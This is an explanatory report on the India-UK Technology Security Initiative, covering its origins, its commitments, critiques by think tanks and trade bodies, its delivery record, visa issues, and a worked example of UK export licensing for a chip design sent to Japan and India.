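# Assessments and criticisms of the India-UK Technology Security Initiative

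## What the initiative is and who has assessed it

The India-UK Technology Security Initiative (TSI) is an agreement under which India and the United Kingdom cooperate on seven technologies: telecoms, critical minerals, semiconductors, artificial intelligence (AI), quantum technology, biotechnology and advanced materials. The two governments launched it in New Delhi on 24 July 2024. Each country's national security adviser (NSA), who coordinates security policy across government, directs the initiative. Ministries, universities and companies carry out the joint work.

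Think tanks, trade associations, members of the British Parliament and journalists have since commented on the TSI. They differ over whether it produces results, whether its main purpose is security or economic growth, and how far export controls, data rules and AI regulation limit it. The answers depend largely on what the two governments promised each other, which was less than some of the commentary suggests.

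### What the two governments agreed

The fullest official account is the UK government's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative factsheet* (2024), published the day after the launch. Under the initiative, the two NSAs set the priorities and look for where work on one technology depends on work on another. Their deputies review progress every six months. India's Ministry of External Affairs and the UK government committed to setting up a separate mechanism to promote trade in critical and emerging technologies and to resolve licensing and regulatory problems. Another channel would let industry and academia help shape the initiative. Each technology has its own lead ministries and list of proposed work.

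| Technology | Indian lead | UK lead in 2024 | Examples of proposed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | Department of Telecommunications | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | Open RAN, 6G, network security |
| Critical minerals | Ministry of Mines | Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office; Department for Energy Security and Net Zero | Supply-chain observatory, recycling, geological modelling |
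| Semiconductors | Ministry of Electronics and IT | DSIT | Chip design, compound semiconductors, packaging |
| AI | Ministry of Electronics and IT | DSIT | Bias detection, links between research centres |
| Quantum | Department of Science and Technology | DSIT | Dialogue on national strategies, hackathons |
| Biotechnology and health technology | Department of Biotechnology | DSIT | Genomics, low-cost diagnostics |
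| Advanced materials | Department of Science and Technology | DSIT | Graphene, alloys, powders |

Some of the promises are much firmer than others. In telecoms, the governments said they would launch a joint research programme in 2024 and named its funders. Part of that work concerns Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks from interchangeable equipment made by different suppliers. On quantum, which they called "an important area for discussion", they planned a dialogue about possible future research and offered support for smaller activities such as joint hackathons, entrepreneurship training and skills exchanges.

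Much of the initiative's structure already existed. Work on telecoms, semiconductors and AI runs through the Strategic Tech Dialogue, which the two governments held before 2024, and quantum falls under an older dialogue on science and innovation. In July 2024, the initiative mainly added supervision by officials responsible for national security rather than research or trade.

The factsheet creates no legal duties. It has no ratification clause, dispute procedure, withdrawal terms or penalty for a government that fails to act. Its typical verbs are "explore", "encourage", "facilitate" and "seek", and the two governments describe the TSI as "a platform and a strong signal of intent". The initiative also has no budget of its own. The factsheet gives no funding figures, and where it mentions funding it refers to existing bodies such as UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder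 of research. Later announcements included funding for particular projects.

Commentators and ministers often describe the initiative in stronger terms than the factsheet does. The trade association techUK told its members in *The UK and India sign a new Technology Security Initiative* (2024) that the two prime ministers had signed the TSI, but the factsheet refers only to a launch. Chris Bryant, then a British trade minister, called it a "landmark agreement" in a written answer of September 2025, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Technology* (2025). The TSI is only a political agreement, so either government could let a project lapse without breaching any obligation. An outside assessor can judge the governments only against a long list of intentions, few of which have dates.

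### How it arose

The TSI grew out of the 2030 Roadmap, which India and Boris Johnson's government agreed in 2021 as a plan for the wider relationship. *Exploring New Frontiers*, a brief by Nachiappan and Tanwar from the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, says the Roadmap was meant to make the relationship more strategic as the two countries' defence and security interests in the Indo-Pacific converged. Technology was one of the areas they could still develop.

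The TSI took its form from the US-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), which Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, and Joe Biden, then US president, announced in Tokyo on 24 May 2022. According to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2025), the two countries' national security advisers (NSAs) then led the work, which covered AI, quantum computing, semiconductors, telecoms, defence and space. The formal launch followed in January 2023. On his way home from Washington after the launch, the Indian NSA, Ajit Doval, stopped in London to see Sir Tim Barrow, then his British counterpart. Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, broke protocol by dropping in on the meeting, and the British side told the Indians that it found the iCET structure attractive.

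This account comes from Chaudhuri, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025), in *The India-United Kingdom Technology and Security Initiative*, an article from Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They add that India's NSA anchors only two technology partnerships, one with the United States and one with Britain. They see the arrangement as attractive because an NSA can reduce the friction between ministries that slows ordinary cooperation. After Modi visited Washington in February 2025, the Indian and American governments announced TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology) as the renamed successor to their partnership.

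Nachiappan and Tanwar point out that the TSI, the British version of the iCET, puts more emphasis on technical standards and the rules of the internet, and lacks the iCET's clear defence component.

Before the public launch, Barrow travelled to New Delhi for talks with Doval on the planned initiative, as Eastern Eye's *NSA Barrow holds talks with Indian counterpart Doval* reported. Labour then won the British general election of July 2024, and the new foreign secretary, David Lammy, launched the project, which had taken shape under the Conservatives, about two weeks after taking office. The trade agreement that both countries wanted was further off. Negotiators had held thirteen rounds of talks without a breakthrough before elections in both countries interrupted them, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *India and UK launch tech initiative*. The new government could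 announce the TSI at once because it needed neither tariff schedules nor ratification.

### Renewal and the latest reviews

The deputy NSAs held their first half-yearly review in London on 30 and 31 January 2025. That July, the two governments reaffirmed the TSI on its first anniversary. The Tribune's *India, UK mark one year of Tech Security Initiative* (2025) reproduced part of their statement. The governments also adopted Vision 2035 that month, a ten-year plan for the whole relationship that included the TSI. The plan's five pillars are growth, technology and innovation, defence and security, climate and clean energy, and education.

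In July 2025, India and the UK also signed the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA), which is separate from the TSI and, unlike it, is a treaty. The British government expects CETA to add £25.5 billion to annual trade between the two countries in the long run. That figure does not measure the TSI's effects, though ministers tend to present the two together.

Official assessments since then have all been favourable. In the UK government's *India-UK joint statement* (2025), issued in October, the two prime ministers welcomed "tangible progress". On 23 April 2026 Doval received Jonathan Powell, Barrow's successor, in New Delhi for the annual Strategic Dialogue, where they reviewed the TSI and noted advances in telecoms, critical minerals and AI. ThePrint's *India-UK discuss tech, terror & security as both NSAs meet* (2026) and NDTV's *Tech, Terror And Defence* closely follow the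 officials' account of the meeting and contain no outside assessment. On 4 June, before CETA had come into force, the two foreign ministers held the first annual review of Vision 2035 and expressed satisfaction with the TSI, according to News On AIR's *EAM Dr S Jaishankar, UK Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper review progress* (2026), a report from India's state broadcaster.

In July 2026 the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, the UK's lead department for six of the seven technologies. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet moves AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, telecoms to the culture department, and science and innovation to an enlarged business department. It does not mention the TSI. At least three departments now share work that was nearly all DSIT's, which probably makes coordination by the NSA more necessary.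 Every outside assessment discussed below predates the change.

The most recent official statement dates from 3 December 2026, when Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, began a five-day visit to India. The Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (2026) describes the technology partnership as "centred around" the TSI and announces four trials of British AI products in Indian companies. Webindia123's *UK, India focusing on semiconductor, AI security partnerships* (2026) reports that Narayan, speaking to the news agency ANI in Delhi the same day, listed semiconductors, AI adoption and AI security as the priorities. The last recorded review of the TSI as a whole was the foreign ministers' meeting in June.

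### The assessors and their evidence

Few people outside the two governments have examined the TSI closely. Only the Carnegie India article and a report by two trade associations present substantial evidence of their own, and both come from organisations with ties to the initiative or to the governments behind it. The rest of the literature is short briefs, summaries of official documents, and passing mentions in general writing about India-UK relations. None of it is an audit of spending or results.

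Nachiappan and Tanwar were the first of the think-tank writers, with a two-page brief dated 1 August 2024, eight days after the launch. They could draw on the published documents and the example of the iCET, and they say that the TSI's impact "is yet to be assessed". The brief is useful for understanding the initiative's design and motive, but it is not evidence of performance.

The same limit applies to the first Indian press commentary. Sharma's August 2024 Business Standard column, *NSAs weigh in on tech tieup*, saw the TSI as a new paradigm for technology collaboration before there was anything to test that view against. *UK-India Technology Security Initiative* (Barad, 2025), written for the British institute BISI three weeks after the deputy NSAs' first review, predicts that the developments under review will boost collaboration in critical technologies and strengthen defence ties.

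Chaudhuri and colleagues had much better access. For their May 2025 article, they convened a closed meeting with the Centre for Grand Strategy at King's College London, attended by sixty participants, including senior officials, scientists, entrepreneurs, funders and investors. They also spoke to officials, biotechnologists, vaccine manufacturers, semiconductor firms and data centre companies in London and New Delhi. The trade-off is that most of the testimony is anonymous. They write that "experts argue" or that academics complain without saying who or how many, so readers cannot tell a widely shared view from one person's remark.

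Carnegie India is also fairly close to the Indian government. It co-hosts an annual conference, the Global Technology Summit, with the Ministry of External Affairs, which leads the Indian side of the TSI's trade mechanism. Narayan gave the ANI interview on the sidelines of the 2026 summit. The article, subtitled "Ideas for Change", reads as advice from people who want the TSI to succeed. Because of that sympathy, its criticisms deserve, if anything, some extra weight, and its optimism about particular projects deserves less. Kaushik's *India–UK Technology Security Initiative (TSI)*, a policy update from the Indian institute IMPRI, largely summarises the official text and the Carnegie article, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation.

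The trade associations have a more direct interest. techUK represents technology companies in Britain, and the Confederation of Indian Industry (CII) represents Indian business. techUK's *UK-India Tech and Security Initiative Roundtable*, an invitation to a business meeting alongside the January 2025 review, calls them "joint industry delivery partners" of the TSI. They are therefore judging a programme they help carry out, and their members stand to gain from the changes they propose.

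Their joint report, which techUK (2025) published in July 2025, followed the association's first member delegation to India in February and four months of comments from members of both bodies. It discusses how to implement the TSI and makes five policy recommendations to the two governments. Companies can describe well the obstacles they meet in licensing or regulation, but they have less reason to discuss the public interest that a rule protects.

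The larger foreign-policy institutes have said little about the TSI. Malhotra's January 2025 primer on India-UK relations for the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi briefly mentions it as a product of Lammy's early visit. Researchers at Chatham House in London touched on it in comments and testimony during 2025 while discussing the wider relationship. These mentions show where specialists place the TSI among other India-UK business, but they are not assessments of how well it works.

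Parliament has held one short debate on the initiative, on 28 April 2026 in Westminster Hall, a second chamber where MPs can discuss a topic but cannot call a vote, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative* (2026). Dan Aldridge, the Labour MP who opened the debate, had visited India the month before with the Business and Trade Committee, which was holding an inquiry into trade with the country. The transcript in Westminster Brief's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative* (2026) shows that Aldridge and a colleague from the same trip drew mainly on meetings with Indian and British officials, and that Narayan replied for the government. No one who spoke opposed the TSI, and the most critical intervention concerned human rights in Kashmir. Five MPs took part, compared with the 23 who spoke in the Commons debate on CETA that February.

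## Has it delivered, and how quickly?

The TSI has led to funded telecoms research, two joint centres and several smaller agreements. Most of these came more than a year after the launch, and few have published results. Usually, the two governments listed an intention in the 2024 factsheet, officials reviewed it, the prime ministers announced a project during a visit, and funders then invited proposals. Outsiders can trace this process furthest in telecoms.

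### Telecoms: from research call to joint centre

The governments easily met their 2024 deadline for launching the joint telecoms research programme because their funders had already started. The call for proposals from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), *India-UK joint opportunity in telecommunications research*, let Indian researchers apply from 16 July 2024, eight days before the TSI's launch. It closed on 24 September. UKRI's engineering and physical sciences council (EPSRC) offered £3.5 million, and India's Department of Science and Technology agreed to match it. UKRI's *£7 million UK-India telecoms research collaboration announced* (2024) dates the announcement of this combined funding to the day of the TSI's launch. Each project needed a lead researcher in each country, had to begin by 1 February 2025 and would last four years, so the work should continue until early 2029.

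UKRI expected these projects to run alongside the existing UK-India Future Networks Initiative. The University of East Anglia leads this network with four other British universities and two Indian institutes, and EPSRC has awarded it £1.124 million over four years. Its leader, Gerard Parr, previously ran the British side of a £20 million programme in which the team worked with Indian partners for more than ten years. The research money is real, but much of the work continues a collaboration older than the TSI, and some would probably have gone ahead anyway.

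The India-UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre is a larger and newer commitment. In Mumbai on 9 October 2025, Modi and Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, welcomed its creation. The UK government's *India-UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre* (2025) puts its initial funding at £24 million over four years, from both countries combined, for work on AI in telecoms networks, satellite and airborne networks, and cybersecurity. The plan is to take research from university laboratories through field trials to the market. The UK government also lists BT, Ericsson and Nokia as companies that plan to contribute.

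The two governments justified moving fast by saying that 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, will take shape technically and commercially over the same four years. Nine months later, companies still could not apply for the centre's joint research money. In July 2026, Innovate UK, Britain's innovation agency, invited telecoms firms with fewer than 250 employees to apply for a trip to India that autumn. Its *Global Business Innovation Programme* offered flights, accommodation and meetings with possible partners, but no research funding. Firms would need those partners to bid in funding calls that the two governments still only "plan to issue".

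The table covers the main commitments in the factsheet and the largest project announced since.

| Commitment | Promised | Announced | Money | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future telecoms research | July 2024, for launch that year | July 2024 | £7m | Projects due to start by February 2025 |
| Connectivity and Innovation Centre | Not in the factsheet | October 2025 | £24m over four years | Company research calls still to come in July 2026 |
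| Joint Centre for AI | July 2024, no deadline | October 2025 | None stated | "Several" projects by April 2026, according to the minister |
| Critical minerals observatory | July 2024, no deadline | Second phase, October 2025 | £1.8m for second phase | Expansion still to come in April 2026 |
| Biotechnology work with the UK's Centre for Process Innovation | July 2024, no deadline | October 2025 | None stated | Partnership agreement with Indian institutions |
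| Women's health technology | July 2024, no deadline | By April 2026 | None stated | Letter of intent |
| Semiconductor partnership | July 2024, no deadline | Trade delegation, November 2024 | None stated | A ministerial priority in December 2026 |
| Quantum dialogue and hackathons | July 2024, no deadline | No launch on record | None stated | General agreement in April 2026 to do more |

The sums in the table total £32.8 million, most of it spread over four years. Only the telecoms research has both published funding and a named group of researchers at work. The AI centre is probably operating too, although the ministerial account doesn't name its projects or give their budgets. In biotechnology, the record consists mainly of agreements between institutions. Quantum has the least to show, which is consistent with the governments' cautious language about it from the start.

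### The minister's list and the April 2026 debate

Ministers have had two main occasions to tell Parliament what the TSI had achieved. The first came in September 2025, when Bryant answered a written question about progress in unlocking technology investment through the initiative. In his answer, published by Parallel Parliament, he named only one TSI project, the £7 million telecoms programme. He added that Indian investment had created more than 6,000 jobs in Britain the previous year, but did not say how many were connected to the TSI.

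Narayan gave a longer list of examples in the Westminster Hall debate of April 2026. Parallel Parliament's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative Debate* records him citing the two new centres, a visit by small British biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms to Mumbai and Hyderabad that February, the letter of intent on women's health technology, and the work on critical minerals. He gave no example of a joint project in semiconductors, quantum or advanced materials.

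Narayan also mentioned £1.3 billion of new Indian investment and 1,800 jobs, and named nine Indian companies that were expanding in Britain or had promised to. These figures are weak evidence for the TSI, because companies invest abroad for many reasons and Narayan did not say that the initiative had influenced any of these decisions. His 1,800 jobs are also far fewer than Bryant's 6,000, presumably because the two ministers were counting different things. He described the TSI's own effect on employment in the future tense, saying it "will create good, well-paid jobs in the UK".

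Dan Aldridge, who had called the debate, supported the initiative and said that it was "already delivering". He wanted people to feel the results in towns across the country, including his own constituency of Weston-super-Mare. According to the transcript from Westminster Brief, he said that British partnerships with small and medium-sized firms were "the exception, not the rule", and he thought MPs should help change this by opening doors for local companies. Aldridge gave no figures, so the remark about smaller firms is only an impression, but it is consistent with how the first telecoms money was allocated.

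Jim Shannon, who represents Strangford in Northern Ireland, asked whether firms there would have direct access to the £7 million research programme and the new telecoms centre. Narayan replied that the centre would include opportunities for Northern Ireland. He did not address the research programme, which had closed to applicants 19 months earlier and had only accepted bids led by research organisations. He said the two NSAs had agreed the previous week that the next phase "must prioritise business engagement and growth".

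### Carnegie India's case for more ambition

Chaudhuri and colleagues published their criticism in May 2025, before either of the new centres existed. They found that the factsheet listed many kinds of research collaboration but did not clearly explain why India and Britain should pursue them together. They contrasted this with the iCET, which had the attention of both Biden and Modi and grew from an understanding at the highest level that the US-India relationship was exceptionally important.

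Chaudhuri and colleagues also say that the TSI "seems to be driven at the administrative level". Officials may secure some useful results, but cooperation on advanced chips, quantum computing or, later, jet engines would require researchers and companies to commit years of work to uncertain projects. In their view, people will do this only if political leaders visibly support the effort and can explain its purpose. Without that support, they warn, the TSI might become "yet another science-and-technology bridge" of the kind that both countries already have with others.

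They also suggest that the purpose could be for British firms to develop products at home and invest in making them in India. Britain is strong in research but poor at manufacturing at scale, while India spends less on research but can manufacture cheaply and offers a large market.

Their main remedy is a small number of ambitious joint projects, or "moonshots". One candidate is *in vivo* gene editing, which changes a patient's genes inside the body. Another is semiconductors made from graphene and other materials only a few atoms thick, where the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru has the clean rooms and the University of Manchester has a graphene institute with about $100 million in funding. The governments had already listed cooperation between these two institutions in the factsheet. The article adds a call for a common target and political backing. In quantum, some of the experts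 consulted for the article proposed a joint laboratory that would run around the clock, with one shift in each country.

The other remedies concern money and institutions. Britain's Catapult centres, which cover nine fields from more than 65 locations, give companies research facilities and technical expertise to help them turn new technology into products. Chaudhuri and colleagues propose two such centres in India, for semiconductors and biotechnology, and say that industry leaders and funders are willing to work on them. They also want stable long-term funding, with British bodies such as the Wellcome Trust and Indian ones such as Tata Trusts paying for fellowships and grants. Finally, they would tie the TSI to India's large national missions for semiconductors, critical minerals and AI. India had allocated $8.8 billion to the semiconductor mission alone.

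Later events have addressed part of this criticism. In July 2025 the prime ministers endorsed Vision 2035, which includes the TSI, and in October they announced the two centres in their own names. This gave the initiative the political backing the article said was missing, along with funding. There has been less progress on the strategic rationale. The UK government's text of the October statement lists economic growth, national security and shaping "the future of global innovation", aims that would fit almost any technology partnership.

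The telecoms centre goes further than an ordinary science exchange because the governments intend it to bring products to market and have funded it for four years. But their combined funding averages £6 million a year, which is small for a project described as a moonshot. Neither government has announced a Catapult centre in India.

The link with the national missions is at an early stage. WebIndia123's *UK, India focusing on semiconductor, AI security partnerships, says UK AI Minister* (2026) reports that Narayan spoke in December of combining British research with India's semiconductor mission but named no project or budget. In April, Indian officials had described a new semiconductor plant in Odisha, a joint effort by British and Indian firms, as a milestone. ThePrint's *India-UK discuss tech, terror & security as both NSAs meet* (2026) presents the plant as an achievement of the wider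 relationship and does not say what the TSI contributed.

### Research money and commercial products

The trade associations are more concerned with the kind of work the governments pay for. In *Securing the Future* (2025), techUK and CII argue that the TSI's research commitments aim only at creating intellectual property, and that focusing on product development would bring better results. Their example is the £7 million for telecoms, which they say favoured organisations working at low technology readiness levels. These levels run from 1, where a basic principle has been established, to 9, where a technology has been proven in use.

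The rules of the research call support the associations on the telecoms money, because a company could join a project as a partner, contributing cash or help in kind, but could not lead one. But "only" is too strong for the TSI as a whole. In the factsheet, the governments also proposed company pilot projects in telecoms and said they wanted to move advanced materials from lower to higher readiness levels. The argument that public funds should go to commercial work also needs some evidence that private investors will not pay for it. The associations offer a little on semiconductors, where they say many investors do not understand the industry's capital needs and a few firms obtain most of the funding.

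They ask the governments to publish a roadmap for research funding, so that companies know what funding is coming and can take part. They also want a single Catapult-style centre in India for several advanced technologies, because members trying to expand there struggle to find partners. In semiconductors, they propose a council of industry leaders that would regularly check the progress of publicly supported start-ups against their plans.

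techUK and CII had proposed events at which small technology firms could meet large Indian companies and agree contracts before entering the market. Some later schemes move in that direction. UKRI's *New initiatives launched during Prime Minister visit to India* describes InnoXchange, a programme of exchanges between start-ups and business incubators in the two countries. The four AI trials that the Cabinet Office announced in December 2026 go further, because they put finished British products into Indian companies. Exception, an Edinburgh firm, will test AI agents for regulated industries with Infosys, and Vortex IQ will work with HCL Technology on software that finds money a company has earned but failed to collect. The trials resemble the techUK and CII proposal, although the Cabinet Office does not credit either body with the idea. It is too early to know whether any trial will lead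 to a sale.

### Measuring progress

techUK and CII also want the governments to agree in advance what would count as progress. They propose a "Track 1.5" dialogue, a meeting that brings officials together with people from outside government, to accompany each half-yearly review of the TSI. Industry bodies and selected companies, including small ones, would attend alongside several departments from each country. At the start of every year the participants would agree a set of key performance indicators, then review them each quarter and reset the goals where necessary. One lead researcher from each country would share responsibility for the more ambitious goals.

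In their proposal, techUK and CII do not suggest specific indicators or explain who would carry out the quarterly checks when the dialogue would meet only twice a year. Participants who can reset their own goals may also be tempted to lower them. Even so, published goals would be an improvement on the factsheet.

Neither government has given any public sign of adopting the dialogue or the indicators. The prime ministers did not mention either in October 2025, nor did Narayan in April 2026. The business roundtable held alongside the January 2025 review was at most a step towards the promised channel for industry and academia. In June 2026 Nasscom, which represents India's IT industry, set up a UK Technology Advisory Council. According to IANS's *Nasscom forms Technology Advisory Council to boost India-UK tech partnership* (2026), the council advises the Indian High Commission in Britain. It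 therefore gives industry's views to one government, whereas techUK and CII wanted both governments to answer to companies in the same room.

The governments publish too little about their official reviews to show whether the TSI has delivered. On a half-yearly schedule, the deputy NSAs would have met about four times by now, but only their January 2025 meeting appears to have a public record. After the NSAs met in April 2026, the Indian foreign ministry's spokesman posted a short summary, which News On AIR's *NSA Ajit Doval meets his counterpart from UK, Jonathan Powell* (2026) reproduces. It mentions defence, security and world affairs but not the TSI, although other reports confirm that the two men discussed it.

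An outsider could judge the pace from fairly simple information. EPSRC and its Indian counterpart committed to publishing the outcomes of the telecoms call, and a list of awards with start dates would show how quickly that money reached researchers. For the Connectivity and Innovation Centre, it would help to know the date of the first company funding call, annual spending and how many recipients were small firms. The other commitments in the factsheet each need a target date and, after each review, a published note of what has changed. Investment figures would count as evidence only if ministers could show that the TSI had affected a company's decision.

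### Visas and the movement of researchers

Joint research depends on people being able to work in both countries. Chaudhuri and colleagues say mobility seems to underlie all their other suggestions. British and Indian institutions compete with large technology companies for the same specialists and struggle to promise them long careers in fields as uncertain as quantum computing. The two foreign ministries already discuss visas, but Chaudhuri and colleagues call for more staff and fixed deadlines.

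techUK and CII give more detail on the British rules as they stood in July 2025. The High Potential Individual visa is for graduates of leading foreign universities, and eligibility depends on a list of institutions that they describe as centred on the United States. Graduates of the Indian Institutes of Technology did not qualify. A person with a third-class degree from a listed American university could therefore be eligible when a top engineering graduate from India was not. The British government had by then promised to double the number of eligible institutions. techUK and CII welcomed this and asked for more Indian universities on the list, or for a test based on subject and academic performance. A longer list will help the TSI only if it includes the Indian institutions that take part in it.

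Companies that move their own staff to Britain also face higher salary requirements. In April 2024 the British government raised the minimum salary for many work visas from the 25th percentile of earnings in an occupation to the 50th. techUK and CII say that after further changes in July 2025, a business bringing a software engineer from India had to pay at least £52,500. Indian companies told them that this made it harder to fill gaps in technical skills in Britain, especially in AI. The two associations do not identify any TSI project that lost staff or time as a result, so their evidence is stronger for higher costs to employers than for delays to the initiative.

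The people who run the TSI can do little about this. The governments made no commitment on visas in the factsheet, and British ministers set the rules with the aim of reducing net migration. When the prime ministers met in October 2025, they agreed to continue their partnership on migration and mobility, and announced no new visa route for researchers or engineers working on TSI projects.

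## Security, growth and export controls

"Security" in the initiative's name can mean military capability, dependable supplies of minerals, chips and network equipment, or the protection of sensitive technology from theft and misuse. Most of the TSI's work concerns supplies, including the critical minerals observatory, cooperation on chip packaging and research on Open RAN. The two governments offered no clear defence programme. Their main promise on protecting technology was a mechanism to resolve licensing problems, whose stated purpose was to promote trade.

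In practice these aims overlap. A British firm that shares a processor design with an Indian chip company may help both countries depend less on suppliers elsewhere, but the firm loses some control over who uses the design. In the International Agreements Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), from a House of Lords hearing on CETA, Lord Howell of Guildford observed that a chip "may go into a domestic item or a missile".

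### China and defence

Nachiappan and Tanwar say that China is the implicit reason for the TSI and similar partnerships, including the iCET and India's technology council with the European Union. In their view, the United States and its partners want to limit the growth of China's technology industry and protect themselves against losing inputs such as semiconductors. Some countries rely overwhelmingly on China or Taiwan for these inputs, and a crisis in the Taiwan Strait could cut off the supply.

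Nachiappan and Tanwar infer this from the pattern of agreements, without quoting any official on it. The insurance motive fits the TSI well, but the motive of holding China back fits less well because nothing in the published commitments restricts either country's dealings with China.

Kate Sullivan de Estrada of Oxford University gave the Lords committee some support for the insurance motive, saying that Britain and India "share a de-risking agenda" in trade and that CETA had let India present itself as a credible alternative to China. But India needs China as a trading partner. Chatham House's *India–UK free trade agreement signals deepening bilateral relations* (2025) lists that dependence among the limits on how closely India will align with Britain. The dependence would also give the Indian government a good reason to leave China out of the TSI's public aims.

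According to Nachiappan and Tanwar, India and the United States committed under the iCET to producing defence technologies such as drones, artillery and missiles. The TSI has no equivalent commitment. In July 2025, however, the British and Indian governments announced a separate ten-year Defence Industrial Roadmap alongside Vision 2035. Chietigj Bajpaee, a Chatham House researcher, told the Lords committee that the roadmap would help the two countries move from buying and selling equipment towards developing and producing it together.

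The Roadmap partly addresses the criticism, although the TSI remains largely civilian. Bajpaee also warned that joint production would be "easier said than done". He said that just over 3% of India's defence acquisitions in the past decade had come from Britain, and that India prefers deals between governments to the more commercial British approach.

Military exports to India had their own licensing route two years before the TSI. *Notice to Exporters 2022/19* (Leeson, 2022) reports that the British government introduced two open licences for India in June 2022, one for military goods and one for items with both civilian and military uses. They followed a statement by the prime minister about closer defence and security collaboration. The UK government's *Open General Export Licence (Military Goods and Technology)* (2025) is a later version of the military licence.

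### Critical minerals

Security and economic aims coincide most clearly in critical minerals. According to ITLN's *India, UK launch critical minerals supply chain observatory*, G. Kishan Reddy, the Indian minister who helped launch the observatory in June 2026, said these minerals matter for clean energy, electric vehicles, advanced manufacturing and strategic sectors.

The International Energy Agency's *India-UK Critical Minerals Global Supply Chain Observatory* (2026) describes a platform that collects and analyses data to monitor global supply chains. The University of Cambridge is developing it with TEXMiN, a technology hub at the Indian School of Mines in Dhanbad. Google Cloud provides cloud and AI support, according to CPI's *UK-India critical minerals partnership gains momentum with groundbreaking collaboration*.

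If the data showed that most of the supply of a refined mineral passed through one country, manufacturers could look for another source before a disruption, and governments could decide whether to hold stocks. Mukesh Kumar, head of the Cambridge research group, says in the Institute for Manufacturing's *Strengthening UK-India ties on critical minerals* that the project matters for both countries' "national and economic security".

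The second phase widens the observatory's scope and adds a satellite campus in Dhanbad. TEXMiN and Cambridge signed a letter of intent for it on 8 October 2025 at a meeting of the India-UK Critical Minerals Guild, according to SMEStreet's *TEXMiN Signs LoI with University of Cambridge*. Narayan told MPs in April 2026 that the phase had £1.5 million in funding. He corrected the figure to £1.8 million the next day, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Written Corrections* (2026). Cambridge gives the same amount.

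Reddy and Yvette Cooper, then the British foreign secretary, launched the observatory in New Delhi that June, as New Kerala reported in *India-UK Launch Critical Minerals Observatory to Boost Supply Chain Security* (2026). The governments had listed it in the factsheet almost two years earlier. The project's budget can pay for data and analysis but not for a mine or a refinery, so any change in where the minerals come from will depend on other funding.

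The guild is harder to assess because its membership and recommendations do not appear to be public. Narayan told MPs that it was strengthening the two countries' joint capabilities, and he promised to consider its "collective feedback", which suggests that it is an advisory forum.

### Is commerce displacing security?

Narayan's statement in April 2026 that the next phase of the TSI "must prioritise business engagement and growth" could mean that security is giving way to commerce. The two NSAs had agreed on that priority. In the same speech, published by Parallel Parliament, he said that the initiative was "not just about geopolitical security" and spoke at length about jobs and investment. Some later projects fit this interpretation, such as the trial of software that finds uncollected revenue, which the Cabinet Office announced in December. The software has an obvious commercial use and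 little bearing on national security.

Supply chains often become more secure only with investment. The minerals observatory can identify a risky dependence, but a company must then open a mine, refinery or factory somewhere else. Ganeshan Wignaraja of ODI Global, a British think tank, told the Lords committee that India had about 1.5% of global supply-chain trade, compared with about 20% for China. He thought India could not yet manufacture chips and needed better ports and energy supplies and less red tape for investors. India cannot become a serious alternative to Chinese suppliers without a lot of new investment.

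This second argument is convincing for minerals, semiconductors and telecoms equipment, as long as the investment creates an additional supplier. It is much weaker when a company sells an existing product in a new market. The job and investment totals that ministers quote do not separate the two cases, so they cannot show whether growth under the TSI is making either country more secure.

More business in these technologies also means more exports that need the British government's permission.

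### Sending a chip design to Japan and India

Governments control exports of dual-use technology, meaning goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses. A British company needs a licence to send listed items abroad, and sending technical files electronically counts as an export. An open general export licence is a standing permission to send certain items to certain countries. If no open licence covers the export, the company normally applies for a standard individual export licence.

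Suppose a British firm has designed a processor core, the part of a chip that carries out calculations. It wants to send the technical information for producing the core to a customer in Japan and one in India.

The firm first checks the design against the UK government's *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025). Entry 3E002 covers technology for developing or producing processor cores that work with at least 32 bits at a time and exceed any one of three performance limits. One limit is four results per clock cycle in 64-bit floating-point calculations. The entry exempts older designs with features of 0.13 micrometres or more and no more than five metal layers. Separate entries cover software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors (3D006) and the technology for making them (3E505).

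If the design falls under 3E002, the firm can probably send it to Japan under the UK government's *Open General Export Licence (Export of Dual-Use items)* (2026), which came into force on 25 June 2026. The licence covers the main dual-use list except for some excluded items, which the firm must check. The firm registers with the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), the government's licensing body, and keeps records for at least four years. It cannot use the licence if it knows that the customer intends a prohibited use, such as work on nuclear weapons, and it must make enquiries if it suspects one. Otherwise, it can send this and later designs without waiting for a decision each time.

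That licence does not cover exports to India. The UK government has a separate licence for India, the *Open General Export Licence (Dual-Use Items India)* (2025), whose current version dates from 16 December 2025. It covers technology for several kinds of integrated circuit and some specialised semiconductor devices but does not list 3E002. The firm therefore has to apply for an individual licence and wait for a decision before sending the design to India.

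In the first quarter of 2026, UK officials closed 66% of individual export licence applications in their newer licensing system within 20 working days and 92% within 60 working days, or roughly three months, according to the government's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026). In 2024, officials completed 60% within 20 working days, which was below their target, according to Cooley's *UK Government Unveils 2024 Export Control Trends* (2025). The two years' figures are not strictly comparable, because the newer system measures time differently. Both also cover all destinations, and applications for India may be faster or slower than average.

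The firm could not avoid the Indian application by sending the design through Japan. The open licence excludes exports that the firm knows will continue unchanged to an unlisted country, unless another valid licence covers the whole journey. If the Japanese customer worked on the design first, the exclusion would not apply, but Japan's export rules might.

### What companies and universities want

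techUK and CII say that these rules put British companies at a disadvantage when they bid for Indian contracts. Their members find British licences harder to obtain than comparable American or Japanese permissions. By the associations' account, the United States gives India the same treatment as its closest allies under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which lets exporters send certain items without an individual licence. They add that American and Japanese competitors "do not incur any delay". That is too sweeping, since a licence exception helps only with exports that meet its conditions, and the associations support the claim with no waiting times or examples of lost contracts.

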